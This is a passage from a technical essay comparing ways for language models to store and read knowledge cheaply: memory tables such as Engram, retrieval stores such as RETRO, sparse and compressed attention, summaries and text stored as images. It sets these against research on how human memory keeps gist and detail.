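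In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) added memory tables of increasing size to a model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained each version on a trillion tokens. The computation per token barely changed as the tables grew. The table below compares these versions with Llama 2 7B, a dense model that took ten times as much computation to train. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA contains questions that require combining facts from more than one document.

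| Model | Total parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.3 billion | 32.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 |
| 1 million rows | 3.4 billion | 42.9 | 13.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 million rows | 9.8 billion | 51.2 | 14.4 | 18.6 |
| 17 million rows | 36 billion | 58.7 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| 67 million rows | 139 billion | 62.1 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 64.0 | 25.1 | 25.0 |

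The table nearly doubled the TriviaQA score with almost no extra arithmetic, but it took over 130 billion parameters to come close to what Llama 2 achieved with fewer than 6 billion extra dense ones, a ratio of more than 20 to one. Llama 2 was trained on twice as much text, which may explain part of the gap. A trillion tokens may also repeat most facts too rarely to fill a table that large, since Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store a fact efficiently only after hundreds of exposures.

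The advantage also shrank with training. A table raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, by 8.8 points after 200 billion tokens and by 3.4 after a trillion. Berges and colleagues take the early lead as a sign that memory helps a model learn facts faster.

These tables can't replace the rest of the network. Berges and colleagues replaced the usual calculations in several layers with one shared table. Results improved with up to three such layers, then got worse with more. The lookups do hardly any arithmetic, so memory bandwidth limits their speed. Standard software reached less than 400 gigabytes per second on an H100, so the researchers wrote their own, which reached 3 terabytes per second, close to the chip's maximum. As with experts, the choice of rows depends on calculations the model has only just done, so the table is hard to move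 out of fast memory.

### Looking up phrases in advance

DeepSeek's design, Engram, chooses rows based only on the text. For each token, the model takes the two-token and three-token phrases that end there and uses a fixed formula, called a hash, to convert each phrase into a row number, so it doesn't have to search the table. A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token phrases, far more than any table has rows, so different phrases often share a row. Engram therefore uses eight formulas for each phrase length and fetches 16 rows per token, because two phrases are very unlikely to share all their rows.

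The same phrase can also mean different things in different texts, so the model compares the entry it fetched with its own representation of the text so far. It then multiplies the entry by a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 0 if the two don't match.

Cheng and colleagues think that ordinary models waste many layers on recognising familiar phrases. In an example they reproduce, a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, its representation of the last word corresponds to a country in the United Kingdom, by the fourth to a royal title, and only in the sixth to a particular person. A table could supply much of this information at once and leave the later layers free for other work.

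To find out what share of a model's parameters the table should hold, the researchers moved parameters from the experts to the table while keeping the total and active parameter counts fixed. The best models had 20% to 25% of their inactive parameters in the table. Models with much more did worse, and the researchers conclude that memory can't replace computation. For their main comparison, they cut the number of experts from 72 to 55 and used the 5.7 billion parameters this freed, 21% of the model, for a table. They also trained a version with a larger table. All four models below use 3.8 billion parameters per token.

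| | Dense | Experts only | Experts and table | Larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 4.1 billion | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| Parameters in the table | none | none | 5.7 billion | 18.5 billion |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 33.0 | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 15.1 | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
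| MATH (competition problems) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but its results table shows 3.0. The 3.4 belongs to a corrected edition of the test.)

The table helped least with plain facts, at 0.2 and 1.9 points, and most with reasoning puzzles, at 5 points, which is odd for a memory. This fits the idea that the table does work that would otherwise take extra layers. When Cheng and colleagues compared the two models' internal representations, the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled about the twelfth layer of the one without. They also switched the table off in the finished model, which then kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. They conclude that the model stores facts mainly in the table. The test probably exaggerates this, because the model was trained only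 with the table on, and the model built without a table scored nearly as well on TriviaQA as the model with its table on.

Engram's main advantage for storage is that the row numbers are known as soon as the text is, so the computer can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the chip is still working on the first layer. Cheng and colleagues tested this with a table of 100 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H800 chip. A 4-billion-parameter model slowed by 1.9%, from 9,032 to 8,858 tokens per second, and an 8-billion-parameter model slowed by 2.8%. At two bytes per parameter, the table would take up 200 gigabytes. That much ordinary memory cost about $600 before the shortage, compared with $62,000 for the same amount of fast memory bought as H100s.

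Rare phrases could go on even cheaper storage, since a small share of phrases accounts for most lookups. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping the table in a shared pool of memory, which would reduce hardware costs further.

The 100-billion-parameter test measured only speed. Cheng and colleagues report effects on quality for tables of up to 18.5 billion parameters, and tripling the table to that size made little difference on most of the tests above. They suspect that 262 billion tokens were too few to fill it. Training still requires fast memory, because they spread the table across the chips while its parameters are changing.

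If the best split stayed the same at 100 trillion parameters, about 79 trillion would remain outside the table, and at one byte each they would still fill nearly 1,000 H100s. But that split is the best one for a fixed total number of parameters. Someone short of fast memory could instead leave the experts unchanged and add a much larger table in ordinary memory. In a small experiment with tables of up to 13 billion parameters, the model's prediction error fell by a steady amount each time the number of rows was multiplied by the same factor, but nobody has shown how far this trend continues.

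### Searching a store of text

A model can also keep knowledge outside its parameters, as ordinary text. In 2021 Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind built RETRO, which had 7.5 billion parameters and a store of 2 trillion tokens. They cut the text into passages of 64 tokens and used a separate network to convert each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages on similar subjects. While writing, RETRO compared the list for its latest 64 tokens with those in the store, then used the closest passages and the text that followed them to predict what came next.

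A search took about 10 milliseconds and served 64 tokens, adding less than 0.2 milliseconds per token. On a standard collection of texts, RETRO predicted about as well as GPT-3, which had roughly 25 times as many parameters. By that comparison, the store replaced about 170 billion parameters, or one for every 12 tokens of text. The text alone would take up roughly 8 terabytes of hard disk, which would cost about $240, but the fingerprints need more space and faster storage.

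However, GPT-3 was easy to match. OpenAI had trained it on so little text for its size that a much smaller model trained by Hoffmann's rule could have equalled it without a store. Part of RETRO's gain also came from copying passages that nearly matched the test text. The store gave no advantage on mathematics problems, probably because the most similar stored passage does not help solve a new problem.

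Current systems usually search the store with a written query and add the passages they find to the model's input. This works with any model, and the owner can correct or update the store without retraining. But the model has to process every token in those passages, unless the system shortens them first. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, reading 1,000 tokens takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, the same as writing 1,000.

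In 2025 Xinxi Lyu and colleagues gave models of 8 to 70 billion parameters a filtered store of web text that a single server could search in under a second. The store raised the models' scores by 10% on MMLU and by 19% on mathematics problems, so retrieval can help with more than facts. The same year, Jingjie Ning and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University varied the size of both the store and the model. Enlarging the store often improved answers as much as moving to the next larger model, though the gains shrank as the store grew. Medium-sized models gained the most. Answers improved mainly because a larger store was more likely to contain a passage with the answer, and the models became no better at using what they found.

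That exchange rate applies to answering questions from documents. A store of text can replace the parameters that hold facts, but the model still needs enough parameters to interpret the passages and choose what to search for. It seems to be unknown how few parameters a trillion-parameter model could keep and still do this.

### Few neurons at a time

Brains also use only a small part of what they store at any moment. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated from the energy available to the cortex that perhaps fewer than 1% of its neurons can be highly active at once. Carlsmith estimated that the average synapse carries 0.1 to 1 pulses per second, and Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, considers 0.1 the better guess. At that rate, about 3% of synapses would carry a pulse in the 0.3 seconds he allows for a thought, compared with 26% at 1 pulse per second.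 The 3% figure is close to the share of parameters that Mistral Large 4 uses for a token.

In a 1966 memory experiment, Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone had students learn lists of words that belonged to categories such as animals. Students who were then shown the category names recalled many more words than those who were not. When the students who had not seen the names were shown them later, they recalled more words too. They must have stored these additional words all along but could not reach them without a cue.

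Byrnes concludes from his example of the painting and the forgotten school drawing that most of what a brain stores is "dormant" at any given time. In his account, a memory takes part in thinking only if it was active recently or an active thought contains a pointer to it. He adds that whether an AI could also read so little of its store at a time depends on how future algorithms work.

The brain in this example may still have compared the painting with the drawing. A neuron with 7,500 synapses receives about 225 pulses in 0.3 seconds if 3% of its synapses are active. Nearly every neuron in the cortex therefore gets some input during a thought, and most stay silent because the input is too weak. The painting may have partly activated the memory of the drawing, which reached the threshold only when the friend's remark added more input. A router likewise scores all 128 experts before it selects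 four. The brain may search its whole store and read out only a little, and this is feasible because the search happens where the memories are stored.

Either way, the dormant part takes up space, because the next cue could call up any of it. But it could be kept in slower memory. People often need a second or more to recall a name, and in that time a computer could fetch 60 gigabytes from ordinary memory.

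### Knowledge that no cue has pointed to

Reading selectively could be a handicap if reasoning depends on facts that nothing in the problem suggests. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a link between two groups of medical papers that hardly cited each other. One group reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder of the fingers. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit. A system that retrieved only passages similar to "treatments for Raynaud's syndrome" would probably have missed the link.

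Engram is especially limited in this respect, because its cue is the last two or three tokens. A question about the wife of the author of *Hamlet* contains no phrase that would fetch an entry on Anne Hathaway, so the rest of the network has to make the connection. A system that searches repeatedly can do better, since it can look up *Hamlet*, find Shakespeare's name, and search for that next. The same method could have led from Raynaud's syndrome to viscous blood and from there to fish oil, but it would also have produced many useless leads. If every fact suggests 100 others, two steps produce 10,000 candidates and three produce a million, so the system saves reading at first but needs more computation later.

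The results for memory layers count against the objection. With the largest table, the model reached about 83% of Llama 2's score on Natural Questions, which mostly asks for single facts, and 82% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. Relative to Llama 2, the model therefore found combining facts no harder than answering some questions about single facts. As the table grew from 17 to 67 million rows, the HotpotQA score stopped rising while the TriviaQA score kept rising, but the Natural Questions score hardly rose either. Engram's gains on reasoning puzzles also count against the objection, at least for problems that state what they are about.

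None of these benchmarks tests whether a model notices a connection that nobody asked about. Reading the whole store for every token would not guarantee that a model notices such connections, because the fact about fish oil matters only in combination with the fact about Raynaud's syndrome. A store of a billion facts contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. Even if a model with 50 billion active parameters could judge each pair with the arithmetic it uses to process one token, judging them all would take 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the largest published estimate for a training run.

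## Retrieving the gist instead of the full record

Selective reading picks a few records and processes each one at full length. A system could also keep a detailed record in cheap storage, such as a disk, and give the model only a shorter version that is sufficient for the task. For instance, someone deciding whether to renew a lease needs the rent, the term and the notice period, and can leave the full text in a drawer unless there is a dispute. The shorter version is a lossy abstraction, because nobody could reconstruct the missing clauses from it.

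Nobody seems to have proposed this as a way to match a brain with less computation, though parts of the idea are familiar. *Memory³* (2024) compares ways of storing a language model's knowledge by the compute needed to write and read it. It proposes moving some knowledge out of the parameters into a separate memory, so the model can be smaller and need less training data.

Other designs discard the detail when they make the record, or soon afterwards. *Neural Storage* (2021) suggests that a digital memory could have virtually infinite capacity if, like a brain, it pruned data it did not need. *UniGist* (2025) inserts special "gist" tokens into a text as a language model processes it, then discards the ordinary tokens except for a short recent stretch. This saves storage as well as computation, but it is irreversible. Adler and Zehavi point out in *Storage Is Not Memory* (2026) that a system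 that discards content before it receives a question cannot recover that content to answer it.

### How few bits are enough

A 100,000-token record is roughly 400,000 characters of English, or 400,000 bits at the one bit per character that Zheng and Meister use. A 1,000-token summary carries about 4,000 bits, so it can keep only about 1% of the information, and its value depends on which information it keeps.

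Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the fewest bits that keep the average error below a chosen level. For values that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian source), the minimum is

*R* = ½ × log₂(variance / allowed squared error) bits per value.

Suppose a town's daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 °C (a variance of 64) and each day is independent of the last. Keeping the typical error to 1 °C takes ½ × log₂(64 / 1) = 3 bits per day, and keeping it to 4 °C takes one bit. An error of 8 °C takes no bits, because guessing the town's average temperature every day is already that accurate. Each halving of the error adds one bit per day. A thermometer that logs each reading as a 16-bit number uses about five times as many bits as an error of 1 °C requires. However, a program can get close to the minimum only by encoding many days together.

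Someone has to decide which errors matter before using the formula. Princeton's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* gives the example of JPEG images, which leave out fine variations in colour that people hardly notice. Text has no general rule for what to leave out, because a reader may ask about anything in it. In a record containing 1,000 people's birth dates, each date takes about 16 bits. A summary written after someone asks about one person needs only that person's date, but one written beforehand has to include all 1,000. That takes 16,000 bits, four times what 1,000 tokens of English usually carry. A short summary therefore works best when its writer can predict what kind of question readers will ask.

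### Memory for wording and memory for meaning

People often remember what a sentence meant after forgetting how it was worded. In a 1967 experiment by Jacqueline Sachs, people listened to short passages and then judged whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard. If the test came immediately, they noticed almost any change. After 80 more syllables, or about 27 seconds, they still noticed most changes of meaning, but they did little better than chance when only the form had changed, for example from active to passive.

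The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna explain such results with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store the exact wording and the gist of an experience separately and at the same time, that the wording fades sooner, and that people prefer to reason from the gist. Some of the evidence comes from studies in which children learned facts about sticks, such as "A is longer than B" and "B is longer than C", then had to say whether A was longer than C. Brainerd and Johannes Kingma found that the children's accuracy was unrelated to how well they remembered the facts they had been given. The children seem to have reasoned from something simpler, perhaps that the sticks get shorter from left to right.

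Gist can also produce false memories. Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott (1995) read students lists of related words, such as *bed*, *rest*, *awake*, *tired* and *dream*, but left out the word that connected them, *sleep*. The students recalled the missing word for 40% of the lists in one experiment and 55% in another with longer lists. On a later recognition test, they accepted the missing words about as often as words they had heard. These errors would be expected if the students had kept the theme and lost some of the words, but they don't prove that the brain stores gist separately. Hearing *bed* and *dream* may have made the students think of *sleep*, and they may later have mistaken that thought for a word they had heard.

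Several researchers treat such errors as the result of efficient compression. In *Semantic Compression of Episodic Memories* (2018), Nagy, Török and Orbán apply rate-distortion theory to memories of particular events. In their account, a person's general knowledge determines which errors matter, so the brain keeps the details that affect an event's meaning and discards others. In 2025, Nagy, Orbán and Charley Wu extended this into a framework called adaptive compression, which covers both general knowledge and memories of events.

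In *A generative model of memory construction and consolidation*, Spens and Burgess (2024) describe how the brain might rebuild a memory from its gist instead of storing the full record. A network that has learned what forests usually look like can rebuild most of a forest scene from the concept "forest", so the hippocampus doesn't need to store every tree. If the scene included an unfamiliar animal, the network would predict it poorly, so the hippocampus would store the animal in sensory detail.

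Spens and Burgess (2026), in *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, tested a similar scheme on 500 short stories, with a 7-billion-parameter language model in the role of the neocortex. They compressed each story into a single vector (a list of numbers) that takes up one token of the model's input. In one story, Jane oversleeps on her first day at work and arrives an hour late. From the vector alone, the model recalled these events but wrongly added that Jane got lost on the way to the office. Storing one or three of the phrases that were hardest for the model to predict from the vector alongside it made recall more accurate and still took less space than the full story.

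### Whether the detail is gone or out of reach

People may recall only the gist of an event because the brain never stored the detail, because it later lost the detail, or because they cannot retrieve it. Only in the third case would human memory be an example of keeping a full record and retrieving just the gist. In both of Spens and Burgess's models, the brain drops predictable detail when it first stores an event, and it loses more later because the neocortex learns from reconstructions of the event instead of the event itself.

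Their 2026 paper compares the newer model with records of what people remember. In one set, people retold one of four stories right after hearing it, producing 458 retellings. In another, people described events from their own lives, and some described the same events again months later. A language model rated the immediate retellings as already less concrete and less detailed than the stories, and the later descriptions of personal events as less detailed than the earlier ones. This is consistent with people losing detail at storage and more of it afterwards, but it could also mean that detail becomes harder to retrieve, since people can leave out things they would recognise if asked.

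Recognition tests are better at separating details the brain has lost from details it stores but doesn't recall, because they show people the detail itself. In 2008, Timothy Brady and colleagues showed people 2,500 pictures of objects for three seconds each. They then asked them to choose between a picture they had seen and a new one. People were right 92% of the time when the new picture showed a different kind of object, and 87% of the time when it showed the same object in another position or state, such as a cupboard with its door open instead of closed. Few people could have described thousands of such details unprompted, so much of what free recall misses must still be in the brain, at least for some hours.

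The brain never stores other details, or does not retain them. In 1979 Raymond Nickerson and Marilyn Adams showed 36 Americans 15 drawings of a penny, only one of them correct. Although the participants had handled pennies all their lives, fewer than half picked the correct drawing.

The brain also lacks room for a full record, since the eyes alone send far more data in a lifetime than the neocortex could hold. The brain seems to store more than people can readily recall but far less than they experience, so human memory is at best a partial model.

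A machine has less reason than a person to discard anything. High-definition video typically takes about 5 million bits per second, so recording everything a person sees in 70 years of waking hours would take just under a petabyte, or about $28,000 of hard disk at $30 per terabyte. The proposal therefore depends on cheap disks, and the evidence from people mainly suggests that gist is often enough to reason with.

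### The saving on one long record

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a mixture of experts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that uses 49 billion parameters per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, reading a 100,000-token record takes

2 × (49 × 10⁹) × 100,000 ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP,

while reading a 1,000-token summary takes about 10¹⁴, a hundredth as much.

The saving disappears if the model has to make the summary first. Reading the whole record would take 10¹⁶ FLOP, writing a 1,000-token summary would take 10¹⁴, and reading the summary would take another 10¹⁴, so the total would be 2% higher than using the record directly. The summary saves compute only if someone prepares it in advance, uses it many times, or makes it with a process that needs less compute. The table gives the compute per question, excluding the compute for writing the answer.

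| What the model reads | FLOP per question | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ | none |
| Summary it makes afresh each time | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | none |
| Summary it makes once for 10 questions | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 9-fold |
| Summary it makes once for 100 questions | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 50-fold |
| Summary by a model with 1 billion active parameters, made afresh | 3.0 × 10¹⁴ | 33-fold |
| Summary already available | 9.8 × 10¹³ | 100-fold |

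Preparing a summary in advance also takes compute, but the owner can do this work when chips would otherwise be idle. A small model is the only option in the table that can tailor the summary to each question and still save much compute, though it may leave out details that a larger model would have kept.

Long outputs reduce the saving in compute. If the model generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies, those tokens take 10¹⁵ FLOP regardless of how much it has read, and the saving falls from a hundredfold to tenfold.

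A provider can also keep the full record and avoid rereading it. After a model has read a text, the provider can save the resulting numbers, called the cache, and load them when a later request begins with the same text. DeepSeek stores these caches on disk. Each later question then avoids nearly all of the 10¹⁶ FLOP of rereading, but the cache is large. In the simplest design, it takes up about a megabyte per token, or over 100 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, which is more than an H100 can hold.

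Storing a summary alongside the full record takes only about 1% more space, since as text the record is about 400 kilobytes and the summary 4. Reading the 1,000-token summary instead of the full record would cut a dense brain-sized model's compute from 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to 2 × 10¹⁷, but the model would still fill the memory of 1,250 H100s.

### Attention that reads summaries first

Some language models already read a shortened version of their cache. For each earlier token, the cache holds a key and a value, much like a row in Meta's memory table. Ordinary attention reads all of these keys and values each time the model generates a token.

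Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Native Sparse Attention*, have the model look at summaries before details. A small trained network compresses each stretch of 32 tokens into one entry, with a new stretch starting every 16 tokens. The model compares the current token with these compressed entries, and the scores also show which parts of the text matter most. It then reads 16 blocks of 64 tokens in full, most of them chosen by score, along with the latest 512 tokens. For a text of 65,536 tokens, this comes to

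4,096 compressed entries + 1,024 selected tokens + 512 recent tokens = 5,632,

or 11.6 times fewer than ordinary attention reads. For 8,192 tokens the reduction is only fourfold.

To measure the effect on quality, Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion parameters, one with this method and one with ordinary attention. The sparse model did slightly better on average, scoring 0.469 against 0.437 on LongBench, a set of tests on long texts. It gained most on questions that require combining facts from several documents. It also found a hidden sentence every time, wherever it appeared in a 64,000-token text. The researchers suggest that ignoring irrelevant text removes noise. The sparse model did a little worse at summarising government reports (0.307 against 0.324), where most of the text is relevant.

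The same tests show that discarding detail early hurts performance. The researchers applied other methods to the model with ordinary attention and let each read about 2,560 tokens at a time. H2O, which permanently deletes the cache entries that seem least important, scored 0.303. Quest, which keeps every entry and selects which ones to read for each new token, scored 0.392. Both scores are below the 0.437 of ordinary attention, so a model also seems to do better if it has trained with the shortened record from the start. Some methods work without such training, however. *SpargeAttention* (2025) averages the tokens in each block to predict which blocks an existing model can skip, and treats separately any block whose tokens differ too much for an average to represent them.

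Native Sparse Attention is close to the proposal because the details remain available, but it keeps them in fast memory, so it reduces reading but not storage. DeepSeek's later models reduce both by permanently discarding some detail. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, some layers merge every four tokens into one entry and read the 1,024 most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries, about 7,800 for a million-token text. Only the latest 128 tokens remain uncompressed. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, for a million-token text the model needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, V3.2, needs.

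The DeepSeek model's accuracy on long texts is good but uneven. On MRCR, which asks a model to reproduce one of several similar passages from a long conversation, its score was steady up to 128,000 tokens and then declined. At a million tokens it scored 83.5, compared with 92.9 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.3 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Compression may partly explain the decline, since merging removes detail needed for exact reproduction. But DeepSeek did not publish results for the same model without compression, and other models also have difficulty with long texts.

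*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) goes further with a model of 552 billion parameters, plus an Engram table of 196 billion. Several layers share one set of cache entries, and most of the cached numbers take about 4 bits each. The main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, over 1,000 times less than in the simplest design, so a 100,000-token record fits in 89 megabytes. Going from 4,000 to a million tokens of text increases the arithmetic for each new token by only a quarter. One layer still scans the whole compressed text, but it picks out a pool of positions (16,384, for example), and later layers search only that pool. DeepSeek reports that as computation has fallen, storing and moving caches have become more prominent bottlenecks.

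*End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) points out that most of these methods reduce the attention computation for each token but not the number of tokens the model has to process. A model that reads 100,000 tokens with compressed attention still runs all of them through its active parameters, so the 10¹⁶ FLOP in the worked example remain. Avoiding them requires shortening the text before the main model reads it, which can be combined with compressed attention. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also reduces the computation needed for reading by using only 8 billion parameters for most tokens it reads, compared with 16 billion for those it writes. Reading the record then takes 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, a sixth as much as with 49 billion parameters.

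### Text stored as pictures

A picture of a page can take up fewer tokens than the words on it. A text token is one of roughly 100,000 entries in a model's vocabulary, whereas an image token is a list of numbers that can take almost any values, so it can carry more information. *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) tested how much text a model can recover from such images. The model read back about 97% of the text correctly when there were up to ten text tokens for every image token, and about 60% when there were twenty.

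At a compression ratio of ten to one, our 100,000-token record would shrink to 10,000 image tokens, and reading it would take 10¹⁵ FLOP plus the compute needed to process the images. This saves less than a 1,000-token summary would, but the images keep nearly all the wording. DeepSeek's researchers caution that reading text back from images is not enough to show that a model can use a compressed record for other tasks.

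*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026) tests DeepSeek-OCR on one text as it gets longer, using a mode that turns a page into 256 image tokens. At 2,500 text tokens, just under ten per image token, the output was almost perfect, though it changed the name "Xingfu" to "Yingxiu". At 3,000, the model made up the first half-sentence. At 3,500, nothing in the output matched the original, and after 8,500 the model produced only meaningless formatting codes.

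In this single case, the model got the name wrong first, probably because nothing else in the text helped it guess the name. Common words are easier to guess from their neighbours, so the model can still recover them under heavier compression. When the image no longer held enough information, the model wrote plausible sentences instead of leaving a gap.

### Going back to the record

A gist is likely to fail when a task needs exact quotations, names, numbers or a detail that seemed unimportant when someone wrote the summary. The system can retrieve these from the full record if it has a way to find them, such as a link from each sentence of the summary to the passage it came from. Reading the 1,000-token summary and one 2,000-token passage takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, still 33 times less than reading the full record.

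If the summary gives no hint of where the detail is and a search does not find it, the model has to read the whole record. The saving depends mostly on how often this happens. If one question in 100 requires the full record, the model reads on average twice as much per question as it would with the summary alone, and the saving is 50-fold. If one in ten does, the saving drops to ninefold.

Recognising that a gist is not enough may be harder than finding the missing detail. Jane's search for her office and the sentences that DeepSeek-OCR invented were fluent and plausible, and Roediger and McDermott's students were often confident that they had heard *sleep*. Because a system may fill a gap without detecting it, it is safer to check the record whenever an answer contains a quotation, a name or a number. Reading a short passage takes little compute.

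Gists may help most with the connections that selective reading misses. A library of 1,000 records with 100,000 tokens each has 100 million tokens, too many for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to take in at once, and reading them all would take 10¹⁹ FLOP. Summaries of 1,000 tokens each would total a million tokens, the most the model accepts at once, and reading them would take 10¹⁷ FLOP. The model could then look for links across the whole library and read the promising records in full. It would find Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome this way only if both sets of summaries mentioned blood viscosity, and a summary that said only that fish oil is good for the heart would leave that out.
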